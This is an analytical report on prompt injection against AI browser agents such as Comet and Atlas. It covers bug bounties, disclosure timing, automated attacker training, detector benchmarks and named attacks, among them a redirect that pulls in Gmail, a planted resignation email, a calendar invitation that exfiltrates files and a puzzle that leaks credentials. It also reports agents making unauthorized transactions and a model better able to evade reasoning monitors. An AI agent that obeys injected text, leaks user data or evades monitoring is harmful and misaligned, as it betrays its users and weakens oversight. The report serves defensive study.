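The highest safety payment is less than a thirteenth of the highest security payment, but few people earn the maximum in either programme. Days after the launch, Quinn found in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the first two safety awards averaged $500. Security awards had averaged $590.95 over the previous three months.

The 50% rule makes sense for reviewers, who can't investigate every strange answer a model gives once, but it's a poor guide to danger. A hidden message that works 10% of the time would not qualify, but if it reached 10,000 users' agents, it would succeed about 1,000 times. The rule is also hard to apply near the threshold. If an attack works in five out of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

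Perplexity's written rules are much less detailed. *Where do I report security issues?* directs people to the company's Security Center or its vulnerability disclosure programme, without giving a scope or reward amounts. The MIT AI Agent Index also records that Comet has such a programme, and ActiveFence says it used Perplexity's public bug bounty. Perplexity's decisions give a better idea of what the programme covers. The company paid $6,000 for a conventional flaw and eventually accepted prompt injection. Neither ActiveFence nor Simonovich mentions receiving a payment.

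### How long researchers waited

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Among the reports below, only Simonovich's gave that much notice.

| Flaw | Notice before publication | State of the fix at publication |
|---|---|---|
| HashJack, Comet | 118 days | Fixed a week earlier |
| HashJack, Copilot in Edge | 97 days | Fixed four weeks earlier |
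| HashJack, Gemini in Chrome | 94 days | Google had declined to fix it |
| CometJacking, Comet | About five weeks | Unclear |
| Reddit comment, Comet | 26 days | Seemed fixed, but Brave later found that it wasn't |
| Screenshot, Comet | 20 days | Unclear |
| False upgrade message, Comet | 20 days | Not fixed |
| MCP interface, Comet | 15 days, though Perplexity says it couldn't open the report | Not fixed |
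| Omnibox, Atlas | None | Not fixed |

Hacktron waited 97 days before describing the flaw it found in Comet and 40 days before describing the one in Atlas, although the companies had fixed both within about a day. It could wait because users were already safe, but researchers who report prompt injection rarely know when users are safe.

The usual argument for waiting is that publication helps attackers until the company has fixed the flaw. OpenAI follows this principle in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which it prefers to report flaws it finds in other companies' software privately and avoids public bug trackers by default. The argument is stronger in one way for prompt injection, since an attack written in ordinary English is easy to copy. Perplexity made a related point about SquareX, saying that publicity would lead many people to try attacks of their own and that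 if even one succeeded, "we've still failed our users".

Waiting to disclose an exploit also makes sense when the company can fix only part of the problem, because a partial fix at least forces an attacker to find a new wording.

On the other hand, a researcher who waits for a complete fix to prompt injection may never publish. Meanwhile, users keep connecting their email accounts without knowing the risk. If they knew, they could protect themselves by signing out of important accounts or by not asking the assistant to read strangers' pages. Other companies can also learn from a published report. Simonovich had privately warned three companies about HashJack, but any other browser that passed full addresses to its assistant could have had the same weakness.

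Publication also puts pressure on companies that have dismissed a report, as ActiveFence's experience suggests. When a company refuses to fix a flaw, as Google did with HashJack, there is no repair for researchers to wait for before publishing. Google told Simonovich that he could decide when to publish.

ActiveFence tried a compromise when it took its post down on 11 October and republished it four days later, but the attack had already been public for five days. A fixed deadline of a few weeks seems better. It gives a company time to block the known attack and make some general improvements, without letting it delay publication by denying the flaw exists. The researcher can extend the deadline if the company is making progress, and can leave the exact attack text out of the public account.

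This argument doesn't justify NeuralTrust's decision to publish the omnibox attack on the day it found it. OpenAI had not ignored or rejected a report, and ordinary code could have fixed the flaw. OpenAI had taken one day to fix Hacktron's flaw, finishing the day before NeuralTrust published, so even a week's notice might have been enough. Atlas was only three days old, which limited the danger, but users gained little from learning about the flaw a week sooner.

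## Whether the problem can be solved: OpenAI's admission and its patching of Atlas

Within a day, OpenAI fixed the Atlas flaw that Hacktron had found, but it described prompt injection as a whole as an unsolved problem the day after the browser's launch. Two months later, it predicted that the problem would probably never go away completely, and described how it searched for new attacks on Atlas and trained the browser's agent to resist them.

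### Two statements, two months apart

Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, made the first statement on Twitter on 22 October 2025, writing that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend a lot of time and resources trying to fool the agent. Willison called Stuckey's post the most detailed explanation he had seen. He had been disappointed that the launch post mostly referred readers to a safety document for an earlier product.

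Stuckey was describing the state of the field in 2025, and his word "frontier" suggests that research might still solve the problem. He did not say that it could never be solved, or that Atlas was unsafe. OpenAI had run extensive test attacks before launch, rewarded the model during training for ignoring malicious instructions, and built systems to detect and block attacks. It had also given users a logged-out mode and a Watch Mode for sensitive sites. Stuckey thought an agent with the user's logins was best suited to narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart.

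On 22 December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It still expected to reduce the real-world risk "materially" and said that its new method showed early promise. But it also wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult, so it could not promise that its agent would never follow instructions in a stranger's email.

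OpenAI said in both statements that it wants people to be able to trust the agent with their browser as they would a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. This goal is compatible with its admission, because competent colleagues sometimes fall for scams and people still trust them. Willison objected that he would let a friend use his signed-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, whereas an AI system cannot be held accountable. His objection applies better to betrayal than to honest mistakes, but accountability also gives people a reason to be careful.

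Willison was glad that OpenAI had admitted the problem openly, but he remained almost as sceptical about browser agents as before. The admission is compatible with both his view and OpenAI's optimism, because a permanent problem can be either common or very rare.

### How OpenAI searched for attacks

OpenAI's December update to Atlas followed the discovery of a new class of attacks by its own automated testing. The tester was a large language model that OpenAI had trained to attack the browser's agent. It used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which successful attempts earn a reward and so become more likely. The process worked as follows:

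1. The attacker model wrote a possible injection, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. It sent the text to a simulator, which ran the agent as if it had come across that text during a task. The simulator returned the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker used this record to revise the text and ran the simulation again. It repeated this several times before choosing a final version.
4. OpenAI trained the attacker on its successes and failures, so it became better at writing attacks.
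5. OpenAI trained new versions of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that the current agent fell for. This is adversarial training, which aims to teach the agent to ignore such instructions and carry on with the user's task.
6. OpenAI sent a newly trained version to all Atlas users.

The simulator's record is important because OpenAI's attacker could lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. If the attacker learned only that the attack had failed, it would have little information about what to change. With the record, it could find the step at which the agent began to resist or ignore the injected instructions.

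OpenAI expected its own attacker to have an advantage over outsiders because it did not show users the agent's full reasoning. That advantage depends on keeping the reasoning private. Three months later, Guardio's Chen used reasoning intercepted from Perplexity's Comet to revise a phishing page.

The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In the example OpenAI published, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox, with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instructions as genuine, and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

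This attack stole no data, so it would not count as Willison's lethal trifecta. Such attacks are hard to undo. In this case, the letter would come from the user's own account, and the chief executive would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

OpenAI wrote in the same post that it had designed its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but its account of the demonstration does not mention a confirmation request. If the model itself decided when to ask, it may have skipped the question because it was already following the attacker's instructions. If ordinary code had held back every email until the user approved it, the user would have seen a resignation letter where they expected an out-of-office reply.

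OpenAI also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the model's safety instructions, and other safeguards outside the model. It did not say which of these it changed in December, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update relied on the model's training.

Defences that stop a fixed list of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. OpenAI accounts for this by training its agent against an attacker that also adapts. But the agent learns to resist the attacks that this attacker finds, and a person or a stronger model may find others.

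### The missing success rates

OpenAI did not say how often the attacks worked before the December update or how often they worked afterwards. The resignation example shows that the old agent could fail, but not how often. To judge the update, an outsider would need at least these figures:

- how often the same attacks fooled the old agent and the new one, with separate results for attacks that OpenAI had not used in training
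- how often attacks worked after the attacker had adapted to the new agent, and how much computing it needed to find them
- the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed
- how often the new agent wrongly refused or abandoned an ordinary task

Testing the old and new agents on the same attacks doesn't show how hard it is to find new attacks that work. Suppose the old agent fell for 40 attacks out of 100 and the new one fell for only two of them, which would seem to make it 20 times safer. Suppose the attacker then trained against the new agent and wrote another 100 attacks, of which 35 worked. If this took an afternoon, the update achieved very little, but if it took 50 times as much computing as before, the update did what OpenAI wanted, which was to make attacks more difficult and costly.

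OpenAI would also have needed to report on attacks in real use, including how many reached users and how quickly it noticed them. Some of this could have helped attackers, but totals for a past period would probably have revealed little.

OpenAI's March 2026 post gave a 50% success rate only for the email about a company restructuring. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) applied that rate more broadly, reporting that sophisticated attacks on ChatGPT succeeded about half the time. The figure is not an estimate for sophisticated attacks in general, or for attacks on Atlas after the update.

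### What central monitoring can and cannot do

OpenAI's comparison with scams is most convincing for attacks on large numbers of people, because safeguards can greatly reduce the number of victims even if none of them is perfect. For example, if an attacker's email reached 2,000 agents an hour and fooled 2% of them, and OpenAI blocked it after six hours, there would be 240 victims. If better training reduced the success rate to 0.2%, there would be 24. If OpenAI also blocked the email after one hour, there would be four.

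OpenAI also had a chance to notice an attack before it reached anyone. An attacker usually has to try several wordings, and David C advises companies to look for failed actions by the model, which may reveal someone refining an attack. Atlas's model ran on OpenAI's servers, so an attacker who practised on their own copy of Atlas would have left evidence there. OpenAI planned to copy the techniques of real attackers and train its agent against them.

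Monitoring is much less useful when an attacker has only one target. The resignation email, for example, might go to a single inbox and name the user and the chief executive. OpenAI could not learn from earlier victims or protect later ones, because there would be none. Similarly, email companies are better at stopping a scam sent to a million people than one written for a particular accountant. Carefully targeted attacks are also likely to do their victims the most harm.

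A low average risk does not help the person whose agent fails. Banks often refund customers after card fraud, but OpenAI did not mention compensation in its December post, and nobody can undo a chief executive reading a resignation letter or a stranger reading private messages. Someone deciding whether to use an agent should therefore consider the worst thing it could do in their accounts as well as how rarely attacks work. A person who would easily accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of a wrong grocery order may not accept the same chance of losing their savings.

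In October, Stuckey wrote that people needed to learn to use agents responsibly, as they had with computer viruses in the early 2000s. Willison doubted that the average person had ever learned to avoid viruses. He thought phones had done better because their makers tightly restricted what software could do. If he is right, the history of viruses supports limiting agents more than it supports educating their users.

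### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published a similar forecast on 8 December, two weeks before OpenAI's post. In it, David C wrote that there was a good chance nobody would ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can mitigate SQL injection, and that developers could at best make attacks less likely or less harmful. This is a judgement rather than a proof, and it is based on how language models work now, so a different kind of model might change the answer.

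OpenAI and David C mostly agreed about the forecast but emphasized different responses. OpenAI devoted most of its post to making the model harder to fool. David C also recommended training and other ways of making attacks harder, but wanted developers to concentrate on safeguards in ordinary code, which limit what the agent can do even when an attacker fools the model.

One rule he recommended came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger has no right to send email from the user's account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's message should not be able to either. This rule would have prevented the resignation. It would also have stopped the agent from sending anything else after reading the inbox, so the user would have had to turn on the out-of-office reply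 themselves.

David C added that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. OpenAI did not name any tasks that Atlas's agent should never do. It advised users to limit the agent's access to their accounts and to give it specific instructions, because a request to review emails and "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. The advice is sensible but would not have been enough in OpenAI's own example, where the user asked only for an out-of-office reply.

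He also warned developers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and of filters that block known phrases. He mainly feared a repeat of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected SQL databases, and safer methods became normal only after a decade of data leaks. Programmers at least had a complete fix for SQL injection.

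### A stronger attacker

OpenAI published some of the missing kinds of figures in July 2026, though for newer models and not for Atlas. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes another automated attacker, which the company trained together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. They had to finish the task because a model can avoid every attack by refusing to do any work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

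OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on GPT-5.1, an older model, in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The humans found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A company that had relied on the human testers would have thought GPT-5.1 much safer than it was. All such success rates depend on the attacker's skill as well as the model's resistance.

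By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already trained its models from GPT-5.3 onwards against earlier versions of GPT-Red, which made each model more robust than the last but did not protect them from a stronger attacker. This is good evidence for the December prediction that the work would have no natural end.

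OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell had studied, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

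GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack on a simulated copy, then used it on the live system. The attack made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. This supports an assumption behind the December process that attacks developed in a simulator can work on the real product.

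### The browsers that replaced Atlas

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas, with a target date of 9 August. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that the reason was commercial, as OpenAI was cutting side projects and merging ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex into one desktop app. James Sun of OpenAI said that lessons from people who had tried Atlas shaped the new features.

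OpenAI kept working on agents that browse the web. Stan reports that the desktop app gained a built-in browser that can visit sites, log in to accounts and download files. It also gained a cloud browser, in which agents carry out tasks on OpenAI's servers. Other features went into an extension for Google Chrome, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026).

These products carry different risks. A harmful file that an agent downloads in the cloud browser should stay off the user's computer, as happened when Guardio tried PromptFix on ChatGPT's earlier agent. But if the agent is signed in to the user's mailbox, their email is at about the same risk wherever the browser runs. The built-in browser may be riskier than Atlas in one respect if the new app lets its agent download files. OpenAI had barred Atlas's agent mode from doing so, and that restriction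 did not depend on the model's judgement.

The closure also means outsiders can no longer test the December update. They can still compare OpenAI's newer models, but these run in other products and have had several more rounds of training.

### Test results for newer models

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. For some time, these cards included a test of known prompt injections delivered through connectors. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on this test, and the older GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored between 99.8% and 100%. Because every recent model passed, the test could no longer show which one was safer, and OpenAI dropped it the following month.

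GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on harder tests. NeuralTrust, which sells security for agents, noted that the model resisted only 91% of injections in a test involving function calls, in which a model uses outside software. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct messages. This matters for browser agents because they read outside content all the time.

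OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds two more tests, one using indirect injections by GPT-Red and the other using attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The table compares the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card does not name the model behind the 96.23% figure, but it was probably GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Result |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | Resisted 100% |
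| Direct attacks by GPT-Red | Resisted 99.95% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Resisted 96.23% |
| Attacks through function calls | Resisted 91% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | At least one success in 27% of scenarios, on average |

The last row suggests that a persistent attacker would often succeed, though the first row alone might suggest that OpenAI had solved the problem. Both rows describe the same model family, but OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol between some of the tests.

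GPT-6 Astra did much better. It resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, so about one in 480 still worked. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts to have an even chance of getting through, up from about 18 at the earlier rate. But a program can make 330 attempts quickly if nobody stops it.

On Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell roughly threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%, while failures on OpenAI's own test fell 18-fold. The two measures are not equivalent, but one would expect such a difference if Astra had learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than other people's. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to attackers whom OpenAI has not trained against, but its attacks came from a fixed collection, and people who adapted theirs to Astra might have succeeded more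 often.

Not every OpenAI model improved as much as Astra. GPT-6 Sol, from the same family, resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a report on the October system card. If the test was the same, Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra and did only slightly better than the previous generation. A user's protection may therefore depend on which model runs the browser agent.

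Astra may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI mostly tested this by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so the results do not show that Astra hides injections in normal use. But reasoning records were an important part of the December process, and they are less useful if a model leaves out what influenced it.

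Resisting injections is also only part of making an agent safe. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and messaging, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of these tests, and in 8.0% when it had written rules about when to ask the user. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. The rules reduced Sol's unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but barely changed how often Astra disclosed private data, which stayed at a little over 4%.

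## Whether the fixes held: Perplexity's defences and the tests of 2026

Perplexity published much less than OpenAI about how well its agent resisted attacks, but it released a detector for injected instructions and later a large collection of attacks found on live web pages. In 2026, Trail of Bits described its audit of Comet, and outside researchers published new tests of both browsers.

### The audit before launch

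For its April 2025 audit, Trail of Bits divided Comet into two zones: the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chats and the agent. The auditors looked for tools that moved data between the two zones, such as those that fetched pages, controlled the browser and searched the user's history. An attacker who could direct these tools could steal private data or act as the user.

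The auditors built five attacks from four kinds of deceptive text: instructions for summarizing the page, a fake security check, a fake system message, and a fake user message. All five stole the user's Gmail messages after the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page.

Four of the five attacks used a redirect. The page contained instructions for the agent to fetch more material, such as a missing part of the article, from an address on the attacker's site. That address redirected the browser to Gmail, so the agent collected the user's email as if it were part of the page. A filter that searched the page for instructions to open a mailbox would have found none.

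Trail of Bits does not report how often its attacks worked, or whether it repeated them after Perplexity made changes. Guardio's PromptFix attack showed in August 2025 that fake security checks still worked on Comet after launch. That attack did not steal email, so Perplexity may have blocked the email theft that Trail of Bits demonstrated without making the agent better at recognising fake checks.

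The auditors also recommended giving an agent only the permissions it needs, but Perplexity's published research has mostly been about detecting attacks. In February 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented sandbox for Comet. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a hijacked agent can reach.

### How Perplexity's detector works

Perplexity described its defences in its October 2025 post on prompt injection. The Day After AI's *AI Browsers Exposed* lists real-time detection of injections, controls at several stages of a task, and more requests for confirmation before risky actions. It adds that updates in November required more explicit approval on sites where the user was signed in. Perplexity has not published a test of all these defences together in Comet.

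The detection layer is the best documented of Perplexity's defences. In November 2025 Perplexity released BrowseSafe, an open-source detector, with 14,719 web pages for testing it. About half the pages contained an attack, but the attacks were synthetic. Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, then got past the detector by encoding the injected text. LayerX had used the same general trick against Comet's check on outgoing data.

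In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, introduced a larger collection, made mostly of real attacks. The researchers work at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers. They built it as follows:

1. They gathered pages that a browser agent in public use, presumably Comet, had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent had two alarms: a language model that classified pages, and a list of 25 text patterns.
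2. Three other language models judged each page twice. A page stayed if at least four of the six votes found a real attempt to redirect the agent. Of about 1.09 million pages, 58,036 passed.
3. The researchers replaced private details on each page with invented ones but left the attack unchanged. They also made a copy of the page without the attack.
4. After further checks, 32,187 of these pages remained. The researchers added 6,488 from the older collection.

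By these counts, the agent's own classifier also gave many false alarms. It flagged about 603,000 pages, and even if those included every confirmed attack, the six votes rejected roughly nine in ten of its alarms. A company may reasonably prefer a sensitive classifier, but an agent that stopped at every alarm would have refused many ordinary pages. The paper does not describe what the agent did when the classifier flagged a page.

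Chen and colleagues used most of the page pairs to train two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Training on pairs means a detector has to learn what an attack looks like. If the attacks and clean pages came from different sources, it could do well by recognising a topic or layout. On 9,175 pairs kept out of training, the text detector was right more often than any of the 16 other models tested, including GPT-6 Astra. It also cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading models.

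The collection has gaps, though. An attack from a live page could enter it only if one of the agent's two alarms had flagged the page, so the test can't show how often the detector misses attacks that trigger neither. Encoded attacks appear on only 17 of the 38,675 attack pages, two of them in the test set, which is far too few to show whether Perplexity has fixed the weakness that Lasso Security found. The researchers also required each attack to appear in both the page's text and its screenshot, which excludes attacks like Brave's October one, where the words existed only in a picture.

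### What the error rates mean over 10,000 pages

When Chen and colleagues used the text detector to protect an agent, it blocked 94.53% of the pages with attacks and flagged 6.93% of the clean ones. If an agent read 10,000 pages and 1% of them were hostile, which is probably a much higher share than most users encounter, the detector would block about 95 of the 100 hostile pages. It would also flag about 686 of the 9,900 clean pages, so 88% of its warnings would be false.

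If one page in 1,000 were hostile, the detector would catch nine or ten of the ten hostile pages in every 10,000 and raise 692 false alarms. About 99% of its warnings would be false. Nobody has published what share of the pages Comet's users visit are hostile.

The results depend on the form of the page and on how suspicious a page must look before the detector flags it. The table assumes that 100 of 10,000 pages are hostile. In the last three rows, the numbers of hostile pages caught follow from the paper's accuracy scores and false-alarm rates.

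| Detector | Hostile pages caught | Hostile pages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's, on plain text with formatting marks | 95 | 5 | 686 |
| The same, set to give fewer false alarms | 84 | 16 | 87 |
| Perplexity's, on the page's HTML code | 98 | 2 | 134 |
| GPT-6 Astra, on the page's HTML code | 97 | 3 | 1,418 |

The detector works much better on a page's HTML than on the converted text. Comet converts pages before its model reads them, so Perplexity would do best to run the detector before the conversion.

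False alarms also stop the agent from finishing some tasks. In the test, a notice replaced each blocked page, and the agent continued without the page. The share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

### Attackers who revise their text

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Their program first gave the agent the original attack. If that failed, one model analysed what the agent had done and another rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts. OpenAI used a similar method on Atlas, as did Guardio with a phishing page that improved after each refusal.

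The agent in the main comparison ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Without the detector, the original attacks succeeded on 4% of tasks, and the attacker eventually succeeded on 94%. With the detector, those figures were 1.4% and 84%. The detector helped more against an attacker limited to eight attempts, reducing success from 79% to 60%.

A detector that blocks almost 95% of known attacks therefore stopped few of the attackers who could practise against it. It did slow them down, raising the average number of attempts from about ten to 17. That may be useful if the company watches for repeated failures, as David C advises.

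The choice of model mattered more than the detector. With no detector, the attacker succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65% against GPT-5.5. Attacks that required Sonnet 5 to make a change, such as altering a file or sending a message, succeeded only 8% of the time, while those that only had to alter its answer succeeded 41% of the time.

A model that can recognise an attack may still obey it. In a separate experiment with 15 models, Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it when asked only to look for attacks. The agents in *ScamWorld* likewise fell for scams that their models could identify. These results are a good argument for using a separate detector that only looks for attacks.

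None of these experiments used Comet itself, which has other safeguards, including requests for confirmation. The results show how much the detector adds, but not how often attacks on Comet's users succeed.

### A calendar invitation that exposed local files

On 22 October 2025, the day Perplexity published its post about Comet's defences, Zenity Labs reported a new attack to the company. An attacker could use a calendar invitation to take control of Comet's agent and make it send them files from the user's computer. In one version, the agent worked in the background and the user saw no warning.

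Perplexity rated the flaw critical and wrote a rule in ordinary code to stop the agent from opening addresses for local files. Perplexity released this fix on 23 January 2026, according to the timeline in *PerplexedBrowser*, a post on a computer-security forum. Four days later, Zenity found that it could get around the rule by writing the address in a slightly different form. Perplexity began work on the problem that day and released a second patch on 11 February. Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the attack no longer worked, 114 days after reporting the flaw.

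This is the best-documented repair of Comet. The company that found the flaw tested both patches, and the earlier one failed because the programmers had missed one way of writing an address. The final rule does not depend on the model recognising a malicious invitation, so a reworded invitation should not get around it.

The repair protects only local files, however. An invitation that still fooled the agent could direct it to the user's signed-in accounts instead.

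### The University of Washington study

In late January and early February 2026, between Perplexity's two patches, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the latest stable versions of seven AI browsers on a Mac to find out what an agent could reach if a prompt injection succeeded (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They made their own test pages and asked each agent to do tasks such as summarizing a page that displayed another site in a frame or typing text into a form.

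In agent mode, Atlas read the framed site, followed instructions on the page, and could enter what it had read into a form. The researchers used this to steal information from a site displayed inside their page, and also to steal it from a page through a frame inside it, such as one that might hold an advert.

Comet, Claude for Chrome and Gemini in Chrome could also read framed sites and type into forms, but they refused when the researchers asked them to do what the page instructed. Four of the seven browsers are commonly described as vulnerable, but the attack succeeded against only one. The other three would have been open to a more persuasive attack.

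Comet's refusal is modest evidence that its defences had improved since August 2025, when it followed instructions in a Reddit comment. The evidence is limited because Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried a simple request and were not looking for sophisticated injections, whereas Brave had needed only one wording that worked to show that Comet was vulnerable.

The result for Atlas came weeks after OpenAI's December update, but it does not show that the update had failed. In the researchers' basic test, the user explicitly told the agent to follow the instructions on the page, which a real victim would have no reason to do. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a fair objection to using the study to measure the model's resistance, but it does not answer the main criticism that only the model's judgement kept one site's data from reaching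 another.

The paper reports that Perplexity had not replied, while the University of Washington announcement says the company declined the report. The researchers called the responses from Google, Microsoft and Brave thoughtful. Microsoft also helped fund the work, and its Edge browser was among the safer ones, but the researchers published their test pages, so anyone can repeat the tests.

The study also found that Comet mixed information from different sites in its memory. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked which animals a fictional Alice liked, and Comet combined answers from several pages they had visited earlier. A malicious page could exploit this by stating something false, such as the wrong phone number for a bank. The agent might repeat the number weeks later, after losing track of its source. A false statement is not an instruction, so a detector for injected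 instructions might not flag it.

### LayerX's puzzle

In June 2026, LayerX published an attack it called BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is brainwashed into obeying. LayerX tried it on Comet, Atlas, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and all six leaked login credentials.

The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, so the agent learned to answer 5 when asked for 2 + 2. The page then told the agent to open another address and copy the text there. That address redirected to the user's private GitHub repository, where the researchers had left a file of credentials. The agent copied them and passed them to the attacker to finish the puzzle. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the file was harmless and made for the test.

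LayerX argues that the agents dropped their safety rules because the game had persuaded them that their actions had no real consequences. The experiment does not establish this, because the researchers do not report trying the same redirect without the puzzle. Trail of Bits had obtained Gmail messages through a similar redirect in April 2025, and in at least one case the page posed as an article in several parts. The agents in LayerX's test may likewise have failed because they did not check where the redirect had taken them.

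LayerX also found the flaw months before it published the test. It reported the flaw to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI ten days later and to Anthropic in January 2026. LayerX does not give version numbers, the number of runs, or the date of its last test on each product. The result for Comet may therefore predate the changes Perplexity made in November 2025, so it is weak evidence about the browser people were using in June 2026.

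LayerX lists the flaw as fixed in Atlas, without explaining how, and says that Anthropic's patch failed. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. LayerX lists its report to Perplexity as "Closed / ignored". It had submitted that report ten days after Perplexity admitted mishandling the one about HashJack, so Perplexity may have reconsidered some old reports without changing how it handled new ones.

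### Old attacks and new ones

Nobody seems to have published a test of Brave's Reddit comment, its screenshot or the CometJacking link against a 2026 version of Comet, so it is unknown whether those exact attacks would still work. When Brave last published a retest, in August 2025, the Reddit comment attack still worked in some form.

There is better evidence about general techniques, several of which worked again in later tests. LayerX used the redirect from the audit successfully on Comet, about six months later if it ran its test shortly before reporting it. Attacks through comments also still worked. In August 2026, Zenity demonstrated attacks on Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft Edge at the Black Hat security conference. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that one of them used a malicious social-media comment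 to redirect Atlas.

CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the attacks could steal information and take over accounts without a click from the user. But Zenity had begun reporting the individual flaws in late 2025 and early 2026, so the demonstrations do not prove that every browser was still vulnerable that August. *PleaseFix*, a summary by Zenity's Bargury (2026) of a related talk for LABScon, another security conference, mentions Comet's access to the user's files, but Zenity had confirmed in February that this access was blocked.

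Some of the other flaws may not have been fixed. Callahan reports in the news site Forkast that some companies declined to patch flaws that Zenity had found. Bargury describes the browsers' broad access as "design choices, not vulnerabilities", and says the companies rely mainly on training their models to behave safely. A company that regards this access as a feature has little reason to remove it after a report.

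Repairs in ordinary code seem to have lasted better than repairs that depend on recognising an attack. The rule about local files passed Zenity's final test, and months after turning off the interface that SquareX had used, Perplexity had not re-enabled it. By contrast, Guardio got a phishing page past Comet in March 2026 by rewriting it three times. These are only a few cases, and researchers may have been less interested in retesting flaws that a simple rule had closed.

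Attackers also have routes that none of these repairs covers. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) describes how a malicious browser extension could manipulate the agents in Comet, Chrome, Edge and Opera Neon. A better detector for web pages might not help, because an extension can interfere with the browser directly.

### Attacks on real users

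No public report up to early December 2026 seems to identify a Comet or Atlas user who lost data or money through prompt injection. After Brave's first report, Perplexity said it knew of no compromised data (Particle.news, *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*). A class action against Perplexity concerns a different problem, alleging that Comet sends the company the full address of every page a user visits (Slashdot, *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse*, 1 December 2026).

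People have nevertheless put many injections where agents will find them. The 32,187 live pages in *BrowseSafe++* included news sites, shared documents, forums and emails. In the whole collection, about 43% of the attacks were meant to cause an unauthorized action, a third to disrupt the user's task, and 18% to obtain data.

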